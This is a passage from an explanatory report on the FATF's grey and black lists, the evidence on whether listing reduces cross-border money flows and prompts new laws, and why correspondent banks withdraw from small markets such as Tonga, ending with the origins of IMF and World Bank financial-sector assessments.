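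When the ICRG judges that a country has finished its plan, it sends at least five people to check, normally for two days. They look for evidence that the reforms are in place and will last, and that the government still supports them. The visit is much narrower than the original evaluation because it covers only the items on the plan. A country can leave the grey list with poor ratings on other matters, which its next evaluation will cover.

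Under the rule on disagreement, the existing position stands. If the Joint Group, the ICRG and the plenary all fail to agree on whether a country should leave the list, it stays on.

### From persuasion to public lists

For its first ten years the FATF declined to publish a list of offenders. It relied on persuasion and, rarely, public rebukes. In 1996, for example, it warned banks about Seychelles, which had offered immunity from prosecution to anyone who invested $10 million or more there.

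That policy ended in 2000. The FATF drew up 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories", examined 47 places in two rounds, and listed 23 of them as non-cooperative in 2000 and 2001. The first 15 included the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, the Philippines and Russia. None was a FATF member at the time. Russia left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF the following year.

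The IMF and the World Bank objected to the method. Their own assessments of countries' financial systems were voluntary and applied the same standards to everyone. The FATF had judged non-members against special criteria and without their consent, while its members went through the gentler process of mutual evaluation. In 2002 the two institutions agreed to start assessing countries against the FATF standards, and the IMF's board set the condition that the FATF start no new round of listings in the meantime. The FATF accepted, and it removed the last country on its list, Myanmar, in October 2006.

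After a short respite, the FATF created the ICRG. In 2009 the G20 asked the FATF to identify high-risk countries publicly, and in February 2010 it began publishing the two lists it still keeps. The new system meets part of the earlier objection. Only members write the standards, as before, but members and non-members now face the same thresholds, and the FATF has grey-listed members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

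### Monaco and Vietnam

Monaco has fewer than 40,000 residents and earns part of its income by managing foreigners' wealth. It has no seat in the FATF but belongs to MONEYVAL, which adopted its evaluation of Monaco in December 2022. During the observation period, which ran through 2023 and into 2024, Monaco set up an authority that both receives reports of suspicious transactions and supervises the firms that make them. The FATF acknowledged the progress but found it incomplete, and put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024.

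Most of the action plan concerned results. Monaco had to send more requests abroad to trace and seize criminal assets, punish firms that broke the rules, and give its prosecutors and investigating judges more resources. It also had to show that it understood the risk from people who evade income tax in other countries and bank the money in Monaco. Monaco levies no income tax on most of its residents, so the FATF was in effect asking it to enforce other countries' taxes.

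In June 2026, two years after the listing, the FATF found Monaco's plan substantially complete. Tanti's *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (2026) reported that this was a preliminary pass and that the FATF still had to inspect the reforms on site. Brodie's *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit* (2026) reported that the visit was still to come in mid-September. The FATF removed Monaco from the list on 30 October 2026, nearly four years after the MONEYVAL report and 28 months after the listing. HelloMonaco's *Principality Secures Exit from FATF Grey List* (2026) attributed the removal to two years of sweeping reforms.

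The October 2024 changes would not have spared Monaco, a high-income country with far more than two banks. They protect small countries that are poor or have almost no banking, rather than small financial centres.

The FATF put Vietnam on the grey list in June 2023, a year before Monaco, after an evaluation by the APG. The deadlines for ten items in Vietnam's action plan had all passed by the end of May 2025. 品傳媒 reported that at the October 2026 plenary the FATF expressed serious concern at the delay and said it would consider its next step if it saw no concrete improvement by February 2027. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) described Vietnam as "on notice" in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

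On 26 June 2026, a Vietnamese deputy prime minister signed a new national action plan against money laundering and terrorist financing, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent* (2026). Viet Nam News' *Central bank plans to enhance monitoring to prevent money laundering* (2026) reports that in September the central bank was working on a rule to give its supervisors more information about bank executives, large foreign shareholders and politically connected customers. But the rule was still a draft, and the government had only promised the reforms in the plan, more than a year after Vietnam's deadlines had passed.

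Monaco's faster exit fits the idea that a listing puts the most pressure on countries with the most to lose. As a centre for private wealth, Monaco depends more on its reputation with foreign banks than Vietnam does as an exporter of phones and shoes. But Vietnam also had a harder job, because it has about 100 million people and a large cash economy, and it started from weaker laws. These two cases are not enough to tell which explanation matters more. Vietnam's case does show that a country can remain on the grey list for more than three years without finishing its plan.

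Some countries have taken even longer to leave the list. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which left on the same day as Monaco, had been on it for four years, Bulgaria for three and Côte d'Ivoire for two.

### The lists after October 2026

The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 grey-listed jurisdictions in June 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq had just joined, and Algeria and Namibia had just left, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), a notice to businesses in New Zealand. The October plenary removed four and added none, which leaves 18, none of which has a FATF seat of its own.

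| List | Jurisdictions after 30 October 2026 | What the FATF asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Virgin Islands (UK), Yemen | To take the listing into account when judging risk |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | To apply enhanced due diligence |
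| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | To apply enhanced due diligence and restrict dealings |

The FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, as the Securities Commission of The Bahamas reminded local firms in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026). The Commission still encouraged firms to consider the listing in their own risk assessments. A cautious bank may then do more than the FATF asks, and much of the harm that listed countries complain of comes from such decisions.

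Governments can also write the FATF's lists into their own law. Until the end of June 2026, British law required firms to run enhanced checks on customers from countries on either list. Now only the black list triggers that duty automatically, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains, although firms must still run the checks wherever they judge the risk to be high. The regulations refer firms to the FATF's web page for the names, so when the plenary black-lists a country, British firms must run enhanced checks on every customer established there without Parliament or a minister having to act.

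Countermeasures go beyond checks. For example, a state might forbid its banks to open branches in the listed country or order them to end correspondent accounts with banks there. The FATF asks all states to apply such measures to North Korea, mainly because money might reach its weapons programmes. Newsroom America reported that the FATF names four countermeasures for Iran, and 品傳媒 adds that they extend to cryptocurrency firms.

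Iran has resumed contact with the FATF but remains on its list of high-risk jurisdictions. It reported on its action plan four times between January 2024 and August 2025, each time with "no material changes" in the plan's status, according to the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025). A circular from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2025) relays the FATF's position that Iran will stay on the list until it has completed the whole plan.

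Myanmar has been on the black list since October 2022, and the FATF has repeatedly put off countermeasures against it. In May 2026 Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) relayed a warning that the FATF would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by June. The FATF did not impose them in June, and in October it repeated the warning with a new deadline of February 2027.

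## Whether FATF listing reduces money flows and changes laws

The FATF asks foreign banks to do very little about a grey-listed country, yet governments work for years to get off the list. In the best-known explanation, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks and investors act on the public list and so impose a cost that the FATF cannot impose itself (*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, 2019). She calls this market enforcement.

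In theory, FATF listing changes a country's laws by hurting its banks. When the FATF lists a country, foreign banks enter the listing into the models they use to score customers' risk. Payments to and from the country then need more checks, which makes them slower and more expensive. Local banks lose business and press their government to satisfy the FATF, and the government passes the laws the FATF wants. There is strong evidence that listed countries change their laws, but much weaker evidence that they do so because of pressure from banks.

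### Whether banks use the list

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse explained that regulators fine banks that don't look closely enough at risky customers, but there is no agreed definition of a risky country. Banks can easily use the FATF's list to judge this, because it is public, rests on fixed thresholds and fits into a quantitative model. Rating agencies also pay attention to the list. When Panama returned to it, Moody's warned that some foreign institutions might cut back their dealings with Panamanian banks.

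Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) doubt that the list has much influence. They interviewed compliance experts, including staff of companies that help banks screen customers, who said the FATF's list is one of dozens or even hundreds. Employees of the screening companies said their algorithms do not weight it heavily. These companies also sell detailed data on individual customers, so a bank has less need to judge a customer by country. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, publishes a questionnaire of 107 questions for checking correspondent clients. Nine mention the FATF, but none mentions its lists.

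The list can still affect banks indirectly. De Koker, Howell and Morris (2023) point out that the European Union usually adds grey-listed countries to its own list of high-risk countries, for which EU law requires enhanced due diligence. Commercial country ratings also draw on FATF listings. A screening company could therefore give the FATF's list little weight and still count the same listing several times through these other sources. The first step in Morse's argument probably holds, though less firmly than she suggests.

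### Why listed countries are hard to compare with others

If listing makes payments harder, less money should move. But the FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions, such as corrupt courts, put off foreign lenders with or without a listing. A difference in money flows between listed and unlisted countries therefore doesn't show that listing caused it. Researchers usually compare each country with itself before and after listing, and subtract any change common to all countries over the same period.

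A country's evaluation normally comes out a year or more before any FATF listing, so careful banks may already have reduced their business there. Flows then hardly change on the day of the listing, and a researcher who looks only at that day will underestimate the effect. If the FATF lists a country during a currency crisis, a researcher may instead overestimate the effect by attributing outflows to the listing that the crisis caused. Many listed countries also publish few statistics, so models that need complete data exclude them.

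### The dispute over money flows

Morse used quarterly BIS data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending between banks in different countries. She found that these liabilities were about 14% lower when a country was listed. That is larger than the fall of about 10% that Case-Ruchala and Nance calculate for the median country in the financial crisis of 2007–09.

Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the analysis and found that it rested on few countries. Morse's model controlled for inflation, public debt and several other variables, and it discarded a country's data for any quarter in which one of them was missing. That left only 10 of the 47 listed countries and 656 observations. Removing the controls but keeping the same 656 observations barely changed the result. But when Case-Ruchala and Nance used all 47 listed countries and 88 that were never listed, with 2,680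 observations, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no consistent fall in portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

The strength of this null result depends on which of Case-Ruchala and Nance's models one trusts. The full-sample estimate makes an average fall of more than about 7% unlikely. However, they prefer a newer method, which avoids a known bias that arises when countries enter the list at different times. Its 95% confidence interval for the change in quarterly bank liabilities runs from a fall of roughly 35% to a rise of roughly 26%, which easily includes Morse's estimate of a 14% fall. They have shown that her estimate depends on ten countries, but they have not shown that listing has no effect.

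Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in the Inter-American Development Bank working paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, find that grey-listing reduces bank and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP across their methods. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point.

Lagarda and Verastegui estimate the effect of a listing in two ways. First, they compare the few quarters around a listing with other quarters, using control variables that an algorithm selects from a long list. Second, they test for a sudden break in the quarter when the FATF publishes its decision, and find that bank inflows drop by about 1.25% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by about 1.4%. The break in both flows disappeared when they repeated the test as if the listings had happened at other FATF meetings, which is their best evidence that the listing itself matters. Inflows rose when countries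 left the list, but only by 40% to 70% of the earlier drop.

The fall in bank inflows is not statistically significant when the model allows only for fixed differences between countries and for events that affect every country in the same quarter. It becomes significant after Lagarda and Verastegui add controls such as American interest rates. This is odd, because American interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, and the model already allows for such factors. Adding controls can change which observations are complete enough to use, so part of the effect may come from a change in the sample, the same problem that affected Morse's estimate.

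Earlier studies reached different results. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) counted payment messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Grey-listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper, estimated the loss of capital inflows at 7.6% of GDP, far above the other estimates. Of the 89 countries they studied, 78 had been listed at least once, so they had only 11 never-listed countries for comparison.

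In data on 177 countries from 2000 to 2020, De Koker and his colleagues found that development aid and World Bank lending tended to be lower around the time a country was listed and to stay lower after it left the list. They present this as a correlation, since the weaknesses that worry the FATF may also worry aid officials. Case-Ruchala and Nance found a similar fall in World Bank aid in one of their models, but not when they used the newer method.

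### What could reconcile the estimates

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Lagarda and Verastegui concentrate on a few quarters around the listing, where a short dip in inflows would be easy to see. Case-Ruchala and Nance's full-sample estimate averages over the whole time a country spends on the list, so the same dip would barely affect it. But the rebound at delisting doesn't fit this explanation well, because if inflows had already recovered, there would be little left to regain.

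Differences between countries are a more likely explanation. In Lagarda and Verastegui's data, capital inflows fell by about 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 1.2% in advanced ones. The fall was also larger in economies more open to trade. A few countries could lose a large share of their inflows while the average across all listed countries barely changes, so the estimate would depend on which countries had enough data to be included.

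The studies also use different measures. Morse's BIS figures record outstanding balances, while SWIFT messages record individual payments. A bank can turn away many small payments without calling in a large loan. None of these studies measures what a payment costs or how long it takes, although that is the step Morse's theory describes. An importer who pays a higher fee and waits an extra week for the same transfer is harmed, but that harm would not show up in the totals.

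Listing probably reduces inflows modestly around the time it is published, mostly in developing countries that depend on foreign banks. Morse's estimate of 14% and Kida and Paetzold's estimate of 7.6% of GDP look too high as averages for all listed countries.

The drop in inflows is noticeable but not crippling. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, Lagarda and Verastegui's range implies that inflows would fall by $325 million to $650 million in a quarter, or by $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion if the shortfall continued at that rate for a full year. Their own annual figures are lower, at no more than 0.8% of GDP, or $800 million, for either bank or capital inflows. These sums are missing loans, investments and payments, so the loss of national income would normally be smaller.

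### From complaints by local banks to new laws

The evidence on lobbying comes from individual countries. When the FATF put the Philippines on the grey list in 2010, foreign bank lending changed little at first but fell steeply once the FATF threatened a harsher listing, according to Morse. Companies that handle remittances from Filipinos abroad then became important advocates of a new law. Industry groups in Thailand also pushed for reform because they feared the list. Turkey, another of Morse's cases, is a weaker example because it was already an FATF member and the FATF threatened to suspend it, which gave the government a political as well as a financial reason to give way.

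The change in laws is much easier to document. In the talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009 and more than 100 had them six years later. In 2009, none of the countries the FATF later listed had such a law, compared with about 20% of the others. Five years after being listed, nearly all of them had one, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries over a similar period. Some listed countries overtook Germany and Brazil, which the FATF had not listed.

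These raw figures exaggerate the effect, because the listed countries started with the weakest laws and had the most to change. Morse partly addressed this problem in her 2017 doctoral thesis by focusing on countries outside the FATF with similar levels of compliance. She also used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as listing raises the chance of an event in any given period. She estimated that listed countries are eight times more likely to adopt a strong law.

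Controls of this kind cannot distinguish the effect of pressure from banks from that of the listing rules, because a government that wants to leave the list for any reason, including embarrassment, has to pass the laws in its action plan. The surge in new laws shows that governments badly want to get off the list, but it provides little evidence of why. Morse's finding that the countries where cross-border banking matters most complied fastest is better evidence for the role of banks. Even so, those governments may have acted because they expected to lose money, whether or not they had lost any.

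### The rational myth

Case-Ruchala and Nance think countries change their laws mainly because officials expect a listing to cause damage. They call the list's power a "rational myth", a term from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who in 1977 described how organisations adopt procedures because they look rational and technical, without checking whether they work. The FATF has numerical thresholds, trained assessors and long published reports, and officials assume that banks must respond to such a careful process. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of a listing was like "a gun to the head".

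Case-Ruchala and Nance compare the FATF with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC has little control over the world oil price, yet its members and their customers often behave as though it did. If the FATF's list works the same way, the response by foreign banks is an unnecessary step in Morse's causal chain. A listed country's government would pass a new law because it feared the consequences of listing, even if the banks did nothing.

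"Myth" probably overstates the case, though fear of a penalty can move a government even when the penalty is small. A finance minister has to consider the worst outcome as well as the average one. Morse noted in the UCLA talk that Nauru and Vanuatu have both gone through periods when no foreign bank would serve them. A small country may sensibly pass a few laws to guard against that, even if most listed countries suffer little harm.

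The average loss among listed countries may also understate the threat, because governments with the most to lose have the strongest reason to fix their laws during the observation period, before the FATF lists them. The listed countries would then include many that had less to fear or couldn't act in time. Case-Ruchala and Nance reply, correctly, that banks, not governments, decide where money flows, but governments' choices still affect which countries the FATF lists, and so which countries appear in the data.

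If governments comply largely out of fear, a club's rule can bind a country that merely expects to lose something by ignoring it. This power could weaken as governments learn how much harm a listing actually does. The FATF has listed both Panama and the Philippines three times since 2000, according to Lagarda and Verastegui's list of past cases. The repeat listings suggest that the reforms that got these countries off the list did not keep their systems up to standard. They do not prove that either government had stopped worrying about being listed, because the standards became stricter over those years.

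### How banks treat suspicious customers

Market enforcement also assumes that banks pay attention to risk. In experiments published in 2014, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this by posing as customers. They emailed firms that set up companies for clients and asked for a company whose real owner would stay hidden. Mentioning the FATF in some of the emails made no significant difference to whether the firms replied or followed the rules on identifying owners.

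In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) then turned to banks. They set up a dozen companies around the world, according to the description of their replication data. They used these companies to send thousands of emails asking all the world's internationally connected banks for a business account. Some of the companies looked like a corruption risk, some looked like a terrorist financing risk, some hinted at tax evasion, and the rest seemed harmless. The type of company made little difference to how often banks replied and offered an account, or to how well they checked who owned the company.

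Offering the banks more money made no difference either. This counts against greed as a simple explanation, because greedy banks would have been keener on the larger accounts. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks instead follow fixed routines, whoever the customer is.

This fits poorly with Morse's theory but does not refute it. Staff who overlook an obviously suspicious company are unlikely to study the FATF's findings about its home country. However, a bank may automatically check every payment from a listed country, which requires no judgement from staff. The experiment also tested only how banks responded to emails. A bank that offers an account by email may still refuse the customer after seeing the documents.

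### Whether laundering falls

None of these studies measures laundering itself. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that they cannot tell legal from illegal money in their data, and that some of the missing payments may have moved to cryptocurrency or informal transfer services. In that case, listing could push money out of the banks' sight without stopping any crime. Morse said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that terrorist attacks become fewer and less deadly after countries adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing. She added that this is only a correlation, since a government that passes such a law is probably doing other things against terrorism too.

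The closest test of the effect on crime is a study of evaluations, which nearly every country goes through whether or not the FATF lists it afterwards. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) compares countries that had just been evaluated with countries that were not under evaluation at the time. The comparison relies on the FATF setting the order of evaluations years ahead, so that a country's turn has little to do with how its economy or crime rate is developing.

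Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31% after an evaluation. Like Spain's rising convictions, this is a sign of more enforcement, but not necessarily of less laundering. Police may also pursue easy cases to improve the country's rating. Fracassi and colleagues found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud in the four years after an evaluation. They warn against reading this as proof of failure. The crime data are poor, and four years may be too short. Better policing can also increase recorded crime while actual crime falls.

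Trade between countries fell by about 4% after an evaluation, and by less where the two countries' rules had become more alike. Foreign direct investment rose by about 8%. The rise in investment does not necessarily contradict Kida and Paetzold, who found that investment fell after a listing, because most countries that are evaluated are never put on the grey list. Investors may well invest more in countries that improve their rules and still avoid those the FATF has listed.

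## Why banks close accounts in countries they consider risky

Nearly every country, including many that the FATF never listed, has lost some of its correspondent banks since 2011. A foreign bank can have sound commercial reasons to stop serving a country whose banks have done nothing wrong.

### One payment from Tonga

Suppose a hardware shop in Tonga owes $20,000 to a supplier in Taiwan. The shop's bank takes the equivalent in Tongan pa'anga from the shop's account and sends an instruction through SWIFT to its correspondent bank in New York. The correspondent checks the names on the payment against sanctions lists and uses software to look for anything unusual. If it finds no problems, it passes the money to the supplier's bank, which runs its own checks before paying the supplier.

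A correspondent bank in New York that handles payments for a Tongan bank has never met the shop owner whose payment it is processing, so it has to trust the Tongan bank to know its customers. If a name on the payment resembles one on a sanctions list, the correspondent's staff have to ask the Tongan bank for an explanation, even though the payment may earn the correspondent only a few dollars.

If the Tongan bank loses its New York account, it can still send payments through another bank that has one, such as an Australian bank. But the Australian bank will charge a fee and also check each payment. Smets (2025), in *Cross-border payments*, names these repeated checks as one reason sending money abroad costs much more than sending it at home.

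### The correspondent's calculation

All the figures in this table are invented. They show what a correspondent might earn in a year from a small island bank and from a bank with ten times as much business.

| | Small island bank | Bank ten times as busy |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the account | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of checks | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Chance of a $500 million fine | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
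| Average yearly cost of that chance | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Result | $30,000 loss | $20,000 profit |

The larger bank brings ten times the risk but costs only twice as much to check, because the correspondent has to study the country's laws and the bank's management even if there are few payments. That difference alone makes the larger account worth keeping.

The island bank in this example is honest, but one of its customers may have forged papers, or a regulator may later decide that the correspondent should have checked more carefully. Stricter checks would not make the account worth keeping, because spending another $40,000 to halve the chance of a fine would reduce expected fines by only $25,000. The correspondent could break even by raising its fees by half, if the island bank could afford them.

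The correspondent would also break even if the chance of a fine were 1 in 25,000. No bank has enough experience of such fines to tell that risk from one of 1 in 10,000, so the decision may depend on a general impression of the country. Some banks go further and drop whole groups of customers or countries instead of managing the risk of each. Regulators call this de-risking. The island's economy may lose far more than $30,000 when the account closes, but the correspondent doesn't bear that loss.

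### The decline since 2011

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks hosted by the BIS, has used SWIFT records to count active correspondents, meaning banks that sent or received at least one payment message in the year. A bank that deals with several countries counts several times.

The number of correspondent banking relationships fell by about 30% worldwide between 2011 and 2022, while the number of payments rose by 61%, according to *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023), an article in the Reserve Bank of Australia's bulletin. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, counted a fall of 15.5% by the end of 2017, and of 23% for dollar payments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018). The regional figures below come from CPMI (2023).

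| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Change for dollar payments |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia (includes Fiji and Vanuatu) | −62.6% | −76.0% |
| Polynesia (includes Samoa and Tonga) | −54.0% | −65.5% |
| Caribbean | −52.1% | −50.7% |
| South America | −50.5% | −53.8% |
| Western Africa | −22.5% | −29.6% |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% |

These are the latest official figures. The CPMI had promised the FSB yearly reviews only until 2023, and the series ends with data for 2022. Smets was still using the series in October 2025.

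The data only partly support the invented calculation's implication that small markets should lose the largest share of their correspondents. When the CPMI grouped countries by GDP, using a different count, those below $10 billion had lost about 20% and those between $100 billion and $1 trillion about 22%. Only economies above $1 trillion had lost clearly less, at 12%. However, small markets start with fewer correspondents, so the same percentage loss leaves them closer to having none.

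Few countries have been cut off from cross-border payments. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, used BIS data on deposits between banks to work out which countries could still pay each other. They found that most pairs of countries without a direct link could pay each other through a third country. Payments could not reach eight destinations by the routes they traced, and four Pacific islands could not send any.

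### The South Pacific

The South Pacific lost about 60% of its active correspondents between 2011 and 2022, but the harm varied. *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* records that the IMF saw no serious pressure in Fiji or Timor-Leste, although Fiji lost 66% of its correspondents and Timor-Leste lost 78%. Most banks in Fiji are large foreign ones, which can often make payments through a parent company. Banks that operate in only one country have no such parent and have suffered most.

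Tonga's losses look smaller, at 49%, but the IMF reported in 2022 that two of its small banks had recently lost their dollar accounts. Tongans abroad send home money worth 43% of the country's GDP, according to the World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024). A bank that loses a correspondent typically needs six to nine months to find another.

The APG, Tonga's regional body, rated the country non-compliant with the rules for checking customers. But Australia's financial intelligence agency judged remittances to the Pacific low-risk in 2017, and a New Zealand study reached the same conclusion about small family transfers in 2021. A correspondent bank in New York may see only the poor rating, and would have to spend money to learn more.

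In early 2024, migrants in Australia and New Zealand paid between 8.7% and 11.2% on average to send money to Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu, compared with a world average of 6.4%. Sending $200 from the United States to Haiti cost 4.9%, although Haiti was on the FATF's grey list and the three Pacific countries were not. Many more people send money to Haiti, so the number of customers probably affects the price more than grey-listing does.

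It is less clear that losing correspondent banks has made remittances more expensive. The NZ Herald reported that costs in the Pacific had risen as competition declined, while the Australian central bank's article found that costs there had slowly fallen. Rice and von Peter found that costs fell in most countries, but generally by less where more correspondents had left. All the countries where costs rose had lost correspondents, but so had nearly every other country, so this is weak evidence that the losses raised costs.

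### Exporters whose banks lose their correspondents

The evidence of harm to trade is stronger. *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, studies exporters in emerging European economies whose local banks had lost correspondents. These firms exported much less, especially the small and medium-sized ones. Higher domestic sales made up only part of the loss, so the firms' revenue and employment fell, and some closed.

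*How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe* uses an unexpected change by the American regulator to address the possibility that correspondent banks may have left places where exporters were already struggling. A decision made in the United States has little to do with how a particular firm in eastern Europe is doing, so if exports fell afterwards, the loss of correspondent banks is the more likely cause.

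Part of the damage comes through letters of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay the exporter once the exporter meets certain conditions. An exporter's bank with few correspondents may be unable to arrange one. In *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade*, Morse (2019) estimated that exports fall by 41% or 53% after a FATF listing; the draft gives both figures. Morse had no data on letters of credit across countries and used the listing as a stand-in for closed accounts. Both estimates are far larger than the best estimates of the loss of capital inflows, so the study of individual firms is the better guide.

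### Separating the causes

Banks' own explanations don't settle whether the rules cause them to close accounts. In an FSB survey cited by Rice and von Peter, about 40% of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy, about a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, and about 22% named compliance or reputation. But a relationship may have become unprofitable because of the checks the law requires. In the invented example, a bank could truthfully give low profits as its reason for closing an account, even if the account loses money only because of the checks and the possible fine.

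Rice and von Peter also compared the share of correspondent banks that countries lost between 2012 and 2018. Countries that the FATF had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more than others did. A short time on the list of monitored countries had little effect, if any. Losses were also larger in countries with a reputation for corruption and smaller in those with growing economies.

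Researchers found no sign that countries lost more correspondents the longer they were under American sanctions. South Sudan, for example, gained correspondents despite years of sanctions. Bank mergers also explained little, since most of the large ones took place before 2012. In Vanuatu, the number of local banks rose by a third between 2011 and 2022 while active correspondents fell by 65%, so a shortage of local banks was not the problem there.

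Comparing countries in this way can explain why some lost more accounts than others, but not why almost all lost some. For example, if larger American fines made banks cautious everywhere, the effect would not appear as a difference between countries. Sanctions could therefore matter more than the results suggest, because a bank fined over Iranian payments may become wary of all its foreign clients.

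The World Bank attributes account closures in the Pacific mainly to a lack of economies of scale and stricter enforcement of anti-money-laundering rules. The two probably work together, because enforcement raised the cost of every account, and those with the least business did not earn banks enough to cover it. Weak controls and corruption made the closures worse in some countries.

### What officials have tried

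The FATF has said since 2014 that its standards do not call for wholesale closures. It tells banks to end relationships case by case, when they cannot manage the risk, and in 2016 it clarified that correspondents do not have to check every customer of their client banks. But in the invented example, the account earns only $20,000 a year before any fine, and a careful review could cost more than that. The FATF does not control the fines either, so its guidance cannot protect a correspondent from an American regulator. The number of active correspondents fell in every region in every year from 2015 to 2022, although it might have fallen faster without the guidance.

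In 2021 the FATF reviewed the unintended consequences of its standards, including de-risking, the exclusion of poor people from banking and harm to charities. In February 2025 it changed the standards to require measures proportionate to the risk and to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. It issued new guidance on financial inclusion that June. These changes could help a villager without a passport open an account in Tonga. They are less helpful to the Tongan bank in keeping its own account in New York, and could even endanger that account if the correspondent bank there mistakes simpler checks for weaker ones.

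The US Treasury has more influence over the correspondent bank's decision, because it helps to enforce the American rules. In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the Treasury recognised low profits as a major cause, recommended more consistent supervision and promised to explore regional ways of combining payments. There is no official count of closures after 2022, so nobody can yet tell from public data whether the strategy or the FATF's later changes have slowed them.

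Combining payments would address the problem of scale. On the invented figures, ten small island banks would cost a correspondent $300,000 a year if it served them separately. If they shared one account that needed no more checking than a single large bank's, the correspondent would make $20,000. But regional schemes are hard to set up. South Pacific central banks planned a shared electronic system for checking customers, but in June 2022 they decided to prioritize national systems. The World Bank partly blames the difficulty of reconciling countries' data protection laws.

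Pacific governments are considering a regional payments mechanism, and the World Bank is financing a temporary backstop as part of a project worth up to $77 million. A bank hired in advance would provide correspondent services to local banks that meet agreed standards. The World Bank's 2024 plan limited this to countries that had lost, or were about to lose, their last correspondent in a major currency. Tonga's two small banks would not have qualified under that test while any other bank in the country still had a dollar account. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a looser test, under which the loss of one bank's correspondent could be enough.

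Four financial institutions offered to provide the service, and the Forum planned to sign a contract by June 2026. The project's steering committee met in the Marshall Islands that month. Ganivatu's account of the meeting, *Pacific advances efforts to strengthen banking links* (2026), mentions no contract and lists the feasibility study for the payments mechanism among the priorities for the next phase.

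### Enforcers that the FATF cannot recall

None of the eight countries in the Pacific project is on either FATF list. Private banks have nevertheless withdrawn services from some of them, which is the kind of loss that makes a listing effective. The United States and Australia, both FATF members, have had to try to persuade the banks to stay, and in July 2024 they held a forum that brought together Pacific governments and correspondent banks (Australian Treasury, 2024).

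The FATF cannot order banks to reopen accounts after it takes a country off its grey list. A bank can close an account with a single decision, but opening one requires months of checks on a client that may never bring in enough revenue to cover their cost. Inflows recover only partly after a country leaves the list, and Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that the likely reason is the expense of rebuilding these relationships.

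The Basel Committee can correct its mistakes more easily than the FATF. Morse argues that because the Committee revises its rules in stages and delays their introduction, it was able to respond when exporters' banks complained about the effects on trade finance. The FATF can also revise its rules, but banks will still decide which clients are worth the risk.

This also weakens the pressure that the FATF relies on. The World Bank concludes that better compliance with the anti-money-laundering rules is necessary to keep correspondent banks in the Pacific but "not sufficient", because the markets would still be small. A government that expects to lose its correspondents whatever laws it passes has less reason to pass them.

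## How IMF and World Bank assessments spread the standards

Since 1999, the IMF, which lends to governments short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for development, have sent staff to assess their members' financial systems against international standards. Nearly every country belongs to both institutions, but most had no part in writing the standards. The staff study how small countries supervise their banks, which a correspondent bank in New York has little reason to do itself.

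### From the Asian crisis to the FSAP

In July 1997 Thailand ran short of reserves to defend its currency, and the crisis soon spread to Indonesia and South Korea. Banks and finance companies in these countries had borrowed dollars short-term and lent the money for much longer, and supervisors had not stopped them. Russia defaulted in August 1998. The G7 governments concluded that weak supervision in one country could hurt others, and that international standards would be little use unless somebody checked whether countries followed them.

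The clubs could not easily check compliance themselves, because they had few staff and no authority over non-members. The IMF already reviewed each member's economy, usually every year, in its Article IV consultations. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP). The following year the Financial Stability Forum, a new group of mostly rich-country regulators and international bodies, chose 12 key standards, including the FATF Recommendations and the Basel Core Principles for bank supervision but not the Basel capital accord.

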